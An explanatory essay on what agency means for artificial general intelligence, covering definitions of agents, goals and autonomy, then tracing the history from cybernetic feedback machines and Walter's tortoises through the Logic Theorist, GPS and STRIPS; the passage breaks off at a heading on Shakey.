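# Agency and artificial general intelligence: what it means for a machine to perceive, act and pursue goals

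## What the question asks: agents, goals and general intelligence

An artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can do most of the cognitive tasks people can do, though the exact definition is in dispute. An agent is a system that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them in ways that tend to achieve a goal. Many definitions of intelligence include agency, but some researchers hold that a system could be generally intelligent and do nothing except answer questions.

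Some AI systems in everyday use answer questions on any subject, such as tax law, Portuguese grammar or why a computer program keeps crashing, and then do nothing until the next question arrives. Others receive the crashing program with an instruction to fix it. Such a system opens the files, runs the program, reads the error message, changes a line and runs the program again, and it may continue for hours before it reports back. Both kinds can contain the same language model, a neural network that learned from a huge body of text to produce more text. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) distinguishes the bare model, which turns a prompt into a response and keeps nothing afterwards, from an agent, which places such a model in a continuing loop of perceiving, reasoning and acting.

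People can disagree about whether the system that fixes the program is more intelligent than the answering system or merely used differently. Engineers can turn the answering system into the fixing system without changing any of the numbers in the network, which suggests that only the use differs. They add a scaffold, which is ordinary software that feeds the model observations, carries out the actions it chooses and keeps its memory. The argument that the fixing system is more intelligent is that it can test its guesses. If its guess about the crash is wrong, the program crashes again, and the system uses that result in its next attempt. The answering system gets that result only if a person reports it. Fixing systems could already do substantial jobs by December 2025. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate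 from that month by the testing organisation METR that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50 percent chance of completing software tasks that take people nearly five hours. Part of the disagreement is about whether to look for intelligence in the network alone or in the network and scaffold together.

### The basic terms

A gardener can illustrate most of the vocabulary. She is an agent because she notices dry soil and waters it, which keeps her tomatoes alive. Her environment is everything outside her that she can sense or affect, including the beds, the hose and the weather, though she can only sense the weather. Her goal is a crop of healthy tomatoes. A goal is a state of affairs that a system's behaviour tends to bring about or maintain even when circumstances change. The gardener waters more in a dry week, stops in a wet one and fetches a can when the hose bursts. Her footprints in the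 beds are only an effect of her behaviour, because if the ground froze she would do nothing to keep making them. Her policy is the rule that determines what she does next, given what she has observed, for instance to water whenever the soil is dry a finger deep. Somebody may have written that rule down, or she may have learned it by practice. A neural network's policy consists of numbers adjusted by training rather than written by a person.

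None of this requires the system to want anything. Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, describe a sponge larva, which has only a precursor of a nervous system but swims towards light, dodges immediate threats and finds a place on the reef to anchor. A grain of sand might drift along the same path, but it would do so without using information about where it is. Philosophers usually require more than this for agency. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) starts from the standard definition of agency as the capacity to act intentionally, and it is doubtful that a larva intends anything.

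Computer scientists have sometimes required much less of an agent. In *A Formal Framework for Agency and Autonomy*, Luck and d'Inverno (1995) count a coffee cup as an agent while it holds someone's coffee, because it serves that person's goal. When it no longer serves anyone's purpose, it goes back to being an object. A definition that requires sensing and acting excludes the cup, because it senses nothing and does nothing to keep the coffee in if somebody knocks it over.

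Autonomy is how far a system works without human direction. A gardener whose employer is abroad has more of it than one whose employer stands beside her, even if both grow the tomatoes they were asked to grow. Some authors define the word differently. In *Autonomy*, Luck, d'Inverno and Munroe distinguish working without intervention, which comes in degrees, from the ability to generate one's own goals, which they treat as more or less all or nothing. They prefer the second meaning. By that definition, a gardener shows autonomy when she decides, unasked, to breed a new rose.

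She can also do her accounts, follow the plot of a film and learn to drive, and the "general" in AGI refers to this kind of range. Definitions differ on how much range is needed and at what level. Sarma and colleagues list eight of them. Several set a standard of performance, such as doing most economically valuable work at or above human level, or matching a well-educated adult across ten areas of cognition. Another requires a system that can formulate and pursue complex goals independently. The choice of definition can therefore settle whether AGI must pursue goals independently. Sarma and colleagues note that a system might excel across many fields and qualify as AGI by the economic standard, yet still lack autonomous goal-pursuit. People also use the term without defining it. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that Nvidia's Jensen Huang and OpenAI's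 Greg Brockman did this when they declared in September 2026 that AGI was here.

### Three things called agency

In its broadest sense, "agency" covers anything that responds to input. *Validity Is What You Need* (2025) describes the simplest artificial agent as a loop in which sensors bring in information, a decision process picks an action, and actuators carry it out. The decision process may be a pure reflex. A light switch with a motion sensor fits this description. Chai and Railton grant it a minimal dimension of agency, but remark that nobody thinks such a device has much.

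A more demanding use covers the pursuit, over many steps, of an assigned goal, meaning one that somebody else has set, such as a user's request. The system has to work out how to reach it. A passenger in a driverless taxi, for example, names a destination and the car chooses the route. *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) uses the word "underspecification" for the degree to which a system can reach a goal without concrete instructions on how. Foster reserves the word "agent" for systems that can do this to a high degree, and defines one by four components: a goal, a memory that lasts from one interaction to the next, an interface to the environment, and a "policy generator" that composes courses of action while the system runs. A robot arm that repeats a preset movement is not an agent by this definition because it has no policy generator. Systems that qualify may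 still not start on their own. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, observes that most current AI agents begin their long sequences of steps in response to a request, a schedule or some other outside event.

The most demanding use requires self-set goals, which a system forms and begins to pursue without anyone having set them. Luck and d'Inverno trace such goals to motivations. In their example, greed is a motivation that describes no particular state of the world, but it can lead to the goal of robbing a bank. They also imagine a factory robot that fits tyres and has a "hunger", which they define as keeping its power level up. When its battery runs low, the robot drops the goal of fitting tyres and generates a new goal, to recharge. A designer gave the robot this hunger, so one could say that the designer indirectly set the recharging goal too. But people did not choose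 their own hunger either, and most of us would still call a decision to cook dinner our own.

Subgoals are a more common source of confusion because they are easy to mistake for final goals. While fixing a program, the coding agent described earlier may try to find out which file changed last. Nobody asked it to do this, but the subgoal serves the assigned goal and ends when that goal does. Chai and Railton say that the goals of present AI systems come mostly from their operators and that the systems have freedom over subgoals and plans, whereas humans also revise their final goals. *Alignment, Agency and Autonomy in Frontier AI* (2025) divides systems into reactive, goal-directed and self-directed ones, much as this report does, and gives AutoGPT as an example of a self-directed system that defines its own objectives. But AutoGPT, a 2023 program that runs a language model in a loop, starts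 from a goal that the user types in, so its objectives look more like subgoals.

Agency in any of these uses comes in degrees and has parts that can vary separately. Chai and Railton count seven parts: representing the environment, having goals, attaching expected values to possible behaviours, deciding, planning, learning from feedback, and doing all this independently. They would describe a system by its profile across the seven rather than by a single score. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) proposes a shorter list of steady preferences, operation without supervision and persistence despite obstacles, and deliberately leaves intelligence out of the definition. If that definition works, one can measure a system's agency without first deciding how intelligent it is. Defining intelligence might still require the concept of agency, just as defining "bachelor" requires the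 concept of being unmarried.

### Four ways in which general intelligence might need agency

The boldest claim is that agency is constitutive of general intelligence, just as being unmarried is constitutive of being a bachelor, so that nothing without agency counts as generally intelligent. Some definitions imply this almost directly. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) follows the computer scientist Nils Nilsson, who defined intelligence as the quality that lets an entity "function appropriately and with foresight in its environment". Under this definition, something that does not function in an environment at all cannot be intelligent.

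According to the necessity claim, only an agent could meet the definition, even though the definition doesn't mention agency. Similarly, the definition of an equilateral triangle mentions only its sides, but we can prove that its angles are also equal. Someone who defends the necessity claim needs an equivalent argument, perhaps that a good part of what people do with their minds, such as running a police investigation for a month, is work that only an agent can do.

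The construction claim is that building or training a generally intelligent system requires agency, whether or not the finished system has any. An argument from Chai and Railton lends this some support. An agent acts with an expectation about the result and can learn when the result differs, so Chai and Railton call agency "a core element of how [AI systems] can become more intelligent". Their example is AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Its developers found that it improved as they removed human input. This is good evidence about board games, where a program can easily play millions of games, but it is unclear whether it carries over to most of what people can do.

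The weakest claim is the correlation claim, that agency tends to accompany general intelligence. For example, companies may add agency because customers pay for finished work. Exceptions count little against this claim.

An invented case shows how some of these claims could be false while another is true. Suppose a laboratory trains a system by letting it act. For years it runs chemistry experiments, repairs machines and manages simulated companies, and it learns from whatever goes wrong. Then the engineers freeze it so that it can no longer learn, and remove every means of acting except writing answers to questions. It answers as well as the best specialists in every field. If this frozen system is generally intelligent and is no longer an agent, the constitutive and necessity claims are both false. The construction claim could still be true, because the system needed those years of acting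 to become intelligent.

A defender of the constitutive claim can reply that the frozen system is not generally intelligent, because it can no longer master anything new by trying, or that it is still an agent, whose actions are words and whose goal is a correct answer. The second reply depends on how much agency the claim requires. Hardly anyone would deny that a general intelligence must respond to input, but saying that it must form its own goals is a much stronger claim. Each of the four claims similarly becomes stronger or weaker depending on what "agency" means.

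Authors sometimes mix these claims. On the first page of *General Intelligence Requires Autonomous, Cognitive, Intentional Agents*, Kugele and Franklin (2020) make a claim about correlation, that generally intelligent systems "will likely be endowed with" autonomy, and a claim about construction, that engineers will likely have to create autonomous agents to build such systems. They also hold that a system with no autonomy at all cannot be generally intelligent, and they call autonomy and agency together "a minimal starting point for intelligence". Their evidence is that people and animals with reduced autonomy may lose interest in activities, fail to keep their attention on a task or make involuntary movements. But these people and animals were already agents, so their disorders are weaker evidence about a machine that never was one. Kugele and Franklin also say that an autonomous agent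 pursues "its own agenda", yet they accept as autonomous a program that learns to maximise a reward, which is a score its designers chose.

### Four test systems

Four systems make good test cases for any definition of agency or of general intelligence, because they combine range and goal-pursuit in different ways.

| System | What it takes in | What it can do | Goal, and where it comes from | Range |
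|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Room temperature | Switch the heating on or off | A set temperature, from whoever turned the dial | One task |
| Chess program | The position on the board | Make a legal move | A won game, from its programmers | One game |
| Question-only language model | The text of a question | Write an answer | Disputed | Very broad |
| Coding agent | A request, files, error messages | Edit files and run programs | A working program, from the user | Very broad, through its language model |

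A thermostat has a goal in the sense that it maintains a state when circumstances change. If someone opens a window in January, the heating comes on. The thermostat's whole policy can be stated in one sentence. Kugele and Franklin call it an agent, though one that only reacts. Foster's definition would exclude it because its policy was complete before it was installed.

The chess program looks many moves ahead and changes its plan when the opponent does something unexpected. It can beat every human player but cannot do anything else. Its programmers gave it a complete model of its world, the rules of chess. Foster regards this complete model as the main difference between older planning programs and today's agents, which have to find out as they go what a tool does or whether a step can be undone.

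The question-only language model is an oracle, a system that only answers questions and starts nothing itself. It has the range that the chess program lacks, but authors disagree about whether it is an agent. Foster says it is not, because the bare model has no lasting memory and pursues no goal from one exchange to the next. Chai and Railton say that early versions of ChatGPT only react to prompts. Yet Kugele and Franklin describe IBM's Watson, the program that won the television quiz *Jeopardy* in 2011, as a "cognitive software agent", although its job was to answer quiz clues.

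The coding agent meets most definitions of an agent that do not require self-set goals. Ferreira classes it as delegated agency, in which a system acts for someone who has given it limited authority and can take that authority back. The coding agent is most informative when compared with the question-only model. If both run on the same network, any difference in what they achieve must come from the loop, tools and memory that the scaffold adds. None of the four is an undisputed example of a system that sets its own goals, and the standard example of such a system is still a human being.

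## 1943–1951: Feedback machines and the first mechanical account of purpose

Machines that hold something steady are far older than any theory of purpose. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a history of such devices, begins with Ktesibios, a barber and mechanic who built a water clock in Alexandria in the third century BC. He used a float to keep the water in its supply vessel at one level, much as a toilet cistern does. The float sank with the water and opened a valve, then rose and closed it again. James Watt's governor of 1788 regulated the speed of steam engines in a similar way.

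Few scientists of the early twentieth century would have credited such a device with a purpose. Explaining an event by its purpose seemed to mean explaining it by something that had not happened yet, which made "teleology", the study of purposes, disreputable. But Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, finds American psychologists and philosophers discussing whether a thermostat has a purpose as early as 1916 and 1917. The version of the idea that became influential came out of the Second World War, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow were trying to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the project failed, but it led Wiener to think of purposeful behaviour as reducing the difference between how things are and how they should be. Wiener and Bigelow developed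 this idea with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth in a seven-page paper that became a founding document of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

### Four divisions of behaviour

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) consider only an object's inputs and outputs. They define behaviour as any change in an object relative to its surroundings that an observer can detect from outside. They then divide behaviour four times. A target-seeking torpedo, one of their examples, falls on the more sophisticated side of at least the first three divisions.

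They first divide behaviour into active, where the object itself supplies the energy, as the torpedo does with its motor, and passive, where the energy comes from elsewhere, as with a thrown stone.

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls active behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, meaning an end state in which the object has reached "a definite correlation" with something else in space or time. For the torpedo, that state is contact with the ship. A clock does not qualify because, although it runs in an orderly way and its owner has a use for it, its hands are not moving towards any final position. A gun does not qualify either, since one can just as well fire it at random, and the designers of a roulette wheel wanted it to have no purpose.

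Purposeful behaviour may or may not involve feedback, meaning signals from the goal that alter the behaviour as it happens. If the ship turns, the torpedo detects the change and turns too. A snake strikes at a frog too fast for anything it sees after the start to affect the strike. However, the paper also says that all purposeful behaviour may be considered to require feedback. Nahas suggests that the two statements can be reconciled, because the snake needs a signal from the frog to begin its strike and lacks only the continuous correction.

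The last division separates predictive from non-predictive behaviour. An amoeba follows the source that attracts it, while a cat chasing a mouse runs towards where the mouse is going to be. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes second-order prediction, because the thrower has to foresee the paths of both the stone and the target. Rosenblueth and colleagues say that both predictive and non-predictive torpedo-like machines exist. They also suggest that people may differ from other mammals partly in the order of prediction they can manage, which is the closest the paper comes to a scale of intelligence.

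The scheme removes the old worry that explaining purpose requires causes that lie in the future. The torpedo's rudder responds to signals of the present gap between its heading and the direction of the ship. Even if the torpedo runs out of fuel before it reaches the ship, those signals still explain every turn it made.

Rosenblueth and colleagues call the torpedo "intrinsically" purposeful, which can mislead because its goal is assigned to it. The word means only that the torpedo aims itself, whereas a gun needs a gunner. According to Nahas, the philosopher Hans Jonas later complained that this way of thinking confuses serving a purpose with carrying one out.

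### Negative feedback in numbers

This feedback is negative, meaning that it opposes the error. Positive feedback adds to the error, as when a microphone is too close to its own loudspeaker and the sound builds to a howl. Most household thermostats switch the heating on below the target and off above it, so the temperature wavers around the target, but the arithmetic is easier to follow with a thermostat that varies the strength of the heating. Suppose it takes a reading every ten minutes, subtracts the reading from the target to get the error, and supplies enough heat to warm the room by half the error. After the third cycle, someone opens a window for a while and the room cools to 17°C.

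| Cycle | Target (°C) | Reading | Error | Correction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 16 | 4 | +2 | 18 |
| 2 | 20 | 18 | 2 | +1 | 19 |
| 3 | 20 | 19 | 1 | +0.5 | 19.5 |
| 4 (after the window) | 20 | 17 | 3 | +1.5 | 18.5 |
| 5 | 20 | 18.5 | 1.5 | +0.75 | 19.25 |

The thermostat has no information about the window. It responds only to the size of the temperature gap, so it would have done the same after a frost or a power cut, and its designer did not have to list the things that can cool a room. It is also rather crude. If the room steadily lost one degree per cycle, the temperature would settle at 18, two degrees below the target, because correcting half of that error each cycle would only replace the heat lost.

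The size of the correction determines whether the error shrinks or grows. If the device corrects by *k* times the error, the remaining error is (1 − *k*) times the old one. With *k* at 0.5, the error halves each time. If the device can cool as well as heat, the target is 20 degrees and *k* is 2.5, an error of 4 becomes −6, then 9, then −13.5, and the room goes from 16 degrees to 26, to 11, to 33.5. The swings grow whenever *k* is above 2.

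Rosenblueth and colleagues describe the same failure in a machine that chases a moving light and overshoots. They noticed that it resembles a symptom of disease in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain. A patient with this disease sits still without trouble, but when he lifts a glass of water to his mouth, his hand swings more and more widely until the water spills. They proposed that the main function of the cerebellum is to control the feedback in purposeful movement. The comparison with machines led directly to this hypothesis, which physiologists could test. That counts in the comparison's favour, but it does not show that the machine wants the light in the way the patient wants the water.

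### The homeostat

In 1948 the English psychiatrist Ross Ashby built a machine that could recover from faults in its own feedback, such as a reversed wire. A thermostat cannot do this. If an electrician reverses a wire so that cold turns the heating down, the thermostat will keep driving the room away from the target temperature. Ashby called his machine the homeostat, after "homeostasis", the physiologist Walter Cannon's word for the way a body keeps its temperature and blood chemistry steady.

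Ashby explained how the homeostat worked in his book *Design for a Brain* (1952). The machine consisted of four identical units, each with a magnet that swung on a pivot like the needle of a dial. Each needle's position determined the electric current that its unit sent to the other three and back to itself, and these currents moved the needles. A nudge to one needle therefore disturbed all four, and their movements affected the first in turn. Depending on the wiring, the needles either returned to the centre or ran off to the ends of their range.

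Each unit also had a 25-position stepping switch, of the kind used in telephone exchanges. Each position set how strongly, and in which direction, the incoming currents acted on the needle, using values Ashby had chosen at random. The switch moved to its next position only when the needle went outside its limits, and stepping continued until all the needles stayed within their limits. Four such switches allow 390,625 combinations. If Ashby reversed a connection by hand, the machine would usually settle down after some more stepping, with a different wiring.

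An observer saw the needles swing, the switches step and the needles come to rest. Ashby took this as a model of how animals adapt and learn. "Adapt" seems fair, since nobody specified in advance which wiring would work, but "learn" is more doubtful because the homeostat kept no record of its solutions and had to search afresh if an old disturbance returned. Blind search also quickly becomes impractical as units are added, since ten units would have about 95 trillion combinations. Nahas objects to the whole family of machines on the grounds that homeostasis in a body serves to keep the body alive. A homeostat is not harmed if its needle stays out of bounds.

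### The tortoises

Grey Walter's machines came slightly closer to having something at stake, because they stopped when their batteries ran down. Walter, who studied the brain's electrical activity at an institute in Bristol, built his first two "tortoises", Elmer and Elsie, in 1948 and 1949. His technician built six in 1951 that were more reliable. Holland's *The first biologically inspired robots* traces the idea to a wartime talk with the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who was analysing the aiming errors of air gunners. The tortoises, like the 1943 paper, therefore owed something to wartime research on gunnery.

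Walter wanted to test whether complicated behaviour might come from how richly parts are connected rather than from how many there are. He worked out that even two elements, A and B, allow seven patterns: neither is active, only A is, only B is, both are active independently, A drives B, B drives A, or each drives the other.

A tortoise had two sensors, a photoelectric cell and an electrical contact that closed when the shell bumped into something or the floor sloped. It also had two motors, one to drive the front wheel and one to steer it. The cell sat on the steering column, so it always faced the way the wheel was pointing. The column could turn full circle, but only in one direction. Two valves amplified the signals and two relays switched power between the motors.

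In the dark, the steering motor ran continuously and the driving motor ran at reduced power, so the tortoise looped across the floor while its cell swept the room. When the cell detected a moderate light, the steering stopped, the driving motor got full power and the tortoise headed for the light. If the tortoise drifted off course, the cell lost the light and the sweeping began again. A very bright light restarted the steering at half speed, which turned the tortoise away. After a bump, the circuit alternated between pushing and turning until the tortoise was free.

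The tortoise could recharge itself without a further sensor or any part that represented the hutch or food. The charger stood in a hutch with a bright lamp, which repelled a tortoise with a full battery. As the battery ran down, the circuit became less sensitive, so the tortoise responded to the bright lamp as it would to a moderate one and drove in.

Ferreira argues that feedback control explains how a system steers towards a target that is already active, but not which of several possible targets should matter at the moment. The tortoise offered a very small answer, because the state of its battery determined which target mattered. The goal of recharging was Walter's in the sense that he had wired the tortoise to work this way, much as the designer of Luck and d'Inverno's imaginary tyre-fitting robot gave it a "hunger".

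The evidence that the tortoises did this is decent but uneven. Carnegie Mellon University's *Grey Walter Tortoise, Elsie* describes them dancing near the lit hutch until the battery ran low, then going in, and compares their abilities with those of bacteria. For one photograph, Walter fixed a candle to Elsie's back and left the shutter open, so the streak of light shows the path into the hutch. A BBC newsreel from around 1950 is less trustworthy. Holland concludes that somebody had almost certainly disabled the steering to get a straight run home. Part of the film also runs at double speed, and one tortoise's reaction to obstacles was not working.

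One newspaper promised toys that could think, climb stairs and "dance a jig", and TIME's *Science* column called Walter's tortoises "happy beasties" looking for food. Walter encouraged such descriptions. Each tortoise had a small headlamp, and in front of a mirror the lamp flickered and the tortoise jigged about. He wrote in 1950 that, on a purely empirical basis, such behaviour in an animal "might be accepted as evidence of some degree of self-awareness" (quoted in Nautilus, *The Tortoises That Inspired Modern Robotics*).

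The tortoise's wiring can explain this behavior without the tortoise having any information about itself. The headlamp shared a circuit with the steering motor and shone only while that motor ran. When the cell caught the lamp's reflection, the steering stopped and the lamp went out. The reflection then vanished, so the steering started and the lamp came on again. Somebody who only watched the tortoise, as the 1943 paper recommends, might not have found this out. Walter had seen this difficulty. He thought an observer could identify the first four of his seven patterns by watching, but would have to interfere with the system to identify the other three, in which one element drives another.

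### Taylor's objections

The philosopher Richard Taylor attacked the 1943 paper for relying so heavily on outward behaviour. One of his objections was that a thing can seek what does not exist. The paper's definition of a goal refers to "another object or event", and feedback requires signals from the goal. Nahas cites an example that the philosopher Ralph Barton Perry used in 1918, in which a creature hunts for a pin when there is no pin. The creature is plainly looking for something, but there is no object for it to reach a correlation with or receive signals from.

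Taylor also argued that the account makes purpose far too common. It would give a purpose to a roulette wheel with a weight added, because the wheel then tends towards a particular final position, and to a clock that happens to break down at midnight on New Year's Eve. In a note, *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (Taylor, 1950) restates negative feedback as the case in which the effects of an object's behaviour act back on the object "to oppose whatever it is doing". A lake arguably meets that description, because when rain raises its level, more water runs out at the lower end and the level falls.

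Rosenblueth and Wiener replied the same year in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, complaining that Taylor seemed to object to almost everything in their paper. *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes their example of a car that follows a man along a road in order to run him down. They ask what important difference it makes to the analysis whether a human being or a system of sensors and mechanical controls steers the car. They held that purpose must be recognisable from the act, without speculation about what is inside the actor. They also conceded a point, or perhaps took their position further, by accepting that passive behaviour can be purposeful, with a compass needle and a weighted roulette wheel as examples.

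The car is a good example, and the man on the road should jump either way. But it shows only that we can often recognise a purpose from behaviour, not that purpose is nothing more than behaviour. It also doesn't address Taylor's harder case, in which the car keeps searching for the man after he has gone home.

A thermostat suggests a better answer to that case. If it is set to 30 degrees in a room that its heater can warm only to 25, it keeps heating, because it compares each reading with a setting that it contains. A machine can therefore seek something that does not exist. But this answer requires looking inside the machine, which Rosenblueth and Wiener's method excludes. They could instead ask what the seeker would do in other circumstances. For example, the search is for a pin if putting one in the third drawer would end the search there.

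Asking what happens under changed circumstances also rules out the broken clock. If someone pushes its hands forward, they stay where they are, so midnight was not a goal. The test does not rule out the compass, which swings back to north after every push, or the weighted wheel. The lake is also a difficult case. The original paper could exclude it as passive because it supplies no energy of its own, but the reply gave up that defence. Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of 'Feedback'*, noticed that both sides had accepted the concept of feedback on more or less intuitive grounds, which may be why neither settled its limits.

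Taylor was right, then, that even very simple things can have purpose in this sense. One can accept this, as the computer scientist John McCarthy did when he later credited thermostats with beliefs, but then having a goal is very little evidence of intelligence. Taylor preferred a stricter definition, and in a further reply he sketched an account of purpose based on beliefs and desires. That account excludes the compass, but it leaves the problem of telling which machines have beliefs.

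### Turing's test

Ashby and Walter both belonged to the Ratio Club, a dining club that the neurologist John Bates founded in 1949 for people who had had Wiener's ideas before Wiener's book on cybernetics appeared. Alan Turing was also a member. His 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" proposed a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, both out of sight, and tries to work out which is which. The machine only has to converse, and doesn't have to sense its surroundings or move as Walter's tortoises did. Turing predicted that in about fifty years, an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes of questions.

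Like the 1943 paper, Turing's test relies on outward behaviour, but the machine must show a wider range. The interrogator may ask for anything, such as a sonnet, a sum or a chess move, and the machine has to handle the request. It does not have to find a lamp or keep a battery charged. Turing chose typed messages so that a machine would not lose marks for its appearance or physical abilities.

Near the end of the paper, Turing suggested two ways to start building such a machine. One was to begin with an abstract activity such as chess. The other was to give the machine the best sense organs that money can buy and teach it English as one teaches a child, by pointing at things and naming them. He did not know which was right and recommended trying both. In an unpublished report of 1948, he had gone further and imagined a machine with cameras, microphones and wheels that roamed the countryside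 to find things out for itself. He thought this was probably the "sure" way to produce a thinking machine, but too slow and impractical. Turing therefore took seriously something like the construction claim, that sensing and acting might help to make a machine intelligent, but he left both out of his test of whether it was.

By 1951, the tortoises Elmer and Elsie could keep their own batteries charged but could not answer a single question. They are good evidence that a machine can pursue goals in the world with almost no intelligence, and so that goal-seeking is not enough for general intelligence. Turing's test did not require a machine to pursue goals in the world. A machine could pass it without moving anything or sensing anything except typed words, though one might say that it had the goal of passing for a person. Nobody had yet built a machine that could pass, so whether general intelligence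 was possible without goal-seeking in the world remained an open question.

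## 1956–1982: Programs that are given goals and plan for them

Walter's tortoises had sensors and motors but almost nothing between them. Allen Newell and Cliff Shaw of the RAND Corporation and Herbert Simon of the Carnegie Institute of Technology worked on the control system instead. *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving* (Newell, Shaw and Simon, 1958) divides an organism into receptors, effectors and a control system that joins them, then deals almost entirely with the control system. Their program, the Logic Theorist, which dates from 1956, sensed nothing and affected the world only by printing proofs on a long strip of paper, but it could reach a goal through several steps that nobody had laid out for it.

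### The Logic Theorist

A proof in logic is a sequence of statements, each one an axiom, an earlier theorem or a statement that follows from previous ones by a fixed rule. In principle, a computer could generate every possible sequence until one ended in the right theorem. Newell and colleagues estimated that their main procedure of this kind would take hundreds or even thousands of years to prove theorems that the Logic Theorist proved in a few minutes.

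The Logic Theorist saved this time by using heuristics, which are rules of thumb that often help but are not guaranteed to work. One was to work backwards. To prove a statement B, the program searched its memory for a theorem of the form "A implies B", and if it found one, it tried to prove A instead. Newell had learned about heuristic reasoning as a student of the mathematician George Pólya, although Laird and Rosenbloom (1992) point out that the early papers on these programs never refer to him.

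Newell and colleagues tested the program on the first 52 theorems in chapter 2 of *Principia Mathematica*, in which Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell had tried to derive mathematics from logic. The program received the axioms and then the theorems in the book's order, and it stored each theorem it proved for later use. It proved 38 of the 52. About half of the proofs took less than a minute, most of the others took up to five minutes, and a few took 15 to 45. According to History of Information's *Newell, Simon & Shaw Develop the First Artificial Intelligence Program*, the program's proof of theorem 2.85 was new and better than the one its inventors expected.

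The results depended heavily on the order of the problems. With all the earlier theorems in memory, the program proved theorem 2.12 in one step and about ten seconds. When the experimenters left only the axioms in memory, it failed. They then restored only theorem 2.03, and it found a three-step proof in fifteen minutes. Newell and colleagues took this as evidence that the program works as people do, since a hint also helps a student. The evidence is fairly weak, because a hint would help almost any search that gets harder as proofs get longer. The experiment also shows that Whitehead and Russell had done part of the work by putting the theorems in a helpful order.

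### The General Problem Solver

The Logic Theorist's methods applied only to logic. In their next program, the General Problem Solver (GPS), Newell, Shaw and Simon separated the method of search from the subject matter. They called the method means-ends analysis, and it runs as follows:

1. Compare the present state with the goal. If they match, stop.
2. Otherwise, choose the largest difference between them.
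3. Find an operator, meaning an action that changes the state, which is known to reduce that kind of difference.
4. If the operator's preconditions hold, apply it and return to step 1. If they do not, make them a subgoal and use the same procedure to reach it.
5. If this leads nowhere, go back and try a different operator.

*General Problem Solver (A. Newell & H. Simon)* reproduces a trace of the program working on a logic problem. In everyday words, GPS had to turn "It is raining, and if the bus is not running, the train is" into "The train or the bus is running, and it is raining".

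GPS first compared the two sentences as wholes. The rain came first in one and last in the other. A rule that swaps the two sides of an "and" reduces this difference, so GPS applied it and obtained "If the bus is not running, the train is, and it is raining". The part about transport still had an "if" where the target had an "or". GPS considered a rule that converts between "or" and "and", but that rule cannot work on an "if". To meet the rule's precondition, GPS set a subgoal of replacing the "if" with something the rule could use, then rejected this subgoal because it was no easier than the problem it already had. It then found a rule that turns "if not A, then B" into "A or B", which produced "The bus or the train is running, and it is raining". One more swap put the train before the bus. The sentence now matched the target, and GPS stopped after three changes and sixteen goals and subgoals.

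A thermostat also acts to reduce a difference, but only one kind of difference and in only one way. GPS could reduce many kinds of difference in many ways, and it could postpone an action until it had made that action possible. Its search was also much better informed than that of Ashby's homeostat, which tried random wirings until one worked.

The "general" in the program's name refers to its method. For each new subject, a person had to supply the operators, the kinds of difference, their ranking by size and a table showing which operators reduced which differences. GPS still had a wider range than a chess program. By 1969, George Ernst and Newell had used it on eleven kinds of problem, including the Tower of Hanoi puzzle and the one about missionaries and cannibals who must cross a river.

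### STRIPS and the box in the next room

Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI) adapted means-ends analysis for a robot. Their 1971 planner, STRIPS (Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver), combined the strategy of GPS with descriptions written in formal logic (Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, *Shakey*, 2017). STRIPS represents a state of the world as a list of statements, such as "the robot is in room 1", and a goal as a statement that should become true.

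Each operator has three parts. The preconditions must be true before the robot can perform the action. The delete list contains the statements that stop being true when it does, and the add list contains those that become true. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, give two operators that are enough for fetching a box:

| Operator | Preconditions | Delete list | Add list |
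|---|---|---|---|
| Go through a door from room *x* to room *y* | The robot is in *x*; the door connects *x* and *y* | The robot's old location | The robot is in *y* |
| Push a box through a door from room *x* to room *y* | The robot and the box are in *x*; the door connects *x* and *y* | The old locations of the robot and the box | The robot and the box are in *y* |

In their example, door 1 connects rooms 1 and 2, and door 2 connects rooms 2 and 3. The robot is in room 1, the only box is in room 2, and the goal is to have a box in room 1.

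STRIPS first tries to prove the goal from the statements it has, which fails. The proof would succeed if the list contained "box 1 is in room 1", so STRIPS looks for an operator that adds this statement and finds pushing. Pushing requires the robot to be in room 2 with the box. That is not true yet, so it becomes a subgoal. Going through door 1 would achieve the subgoal, and the preconditions for that already hold. STRIPS can now apply the two operators in order:

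| State | Robot | Box 1 | Doors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | In room 1 | In room 2 | Door 1 connects rooms 1 and 2; door 2 connects rooms 2 and 3 |
| After going through door 1 | In room 2 | In room 2 | Unchanged |
| After pushing box 1 through door 1 | In room 1 | In room 1 | Unchanged |

The robot has to leave the room where the box should end up, which a tortoise heading for its lamp would never do. STRIPS also has to be given facts that no person would think to mention, such as the general rule that a door from one room to another also leads back. Without that rule, STRIPS could not infer that the box will go through door 1 in the other direction.

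Fikes and colleagues later extended STRIPS to save successful plans, with blanks in place of the names of particular rooms, doors and boxes. They tried it on five problems. Without saved plans, STRIPS took three to fourteen minutes to produce plans of four to seven steps for the first four problems, and it could not solve the fifth. With saved plans, it solved the fourteen-minute problem in under five minutes and the fifth, which needed eleven steps, in about nine.

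### Shakey

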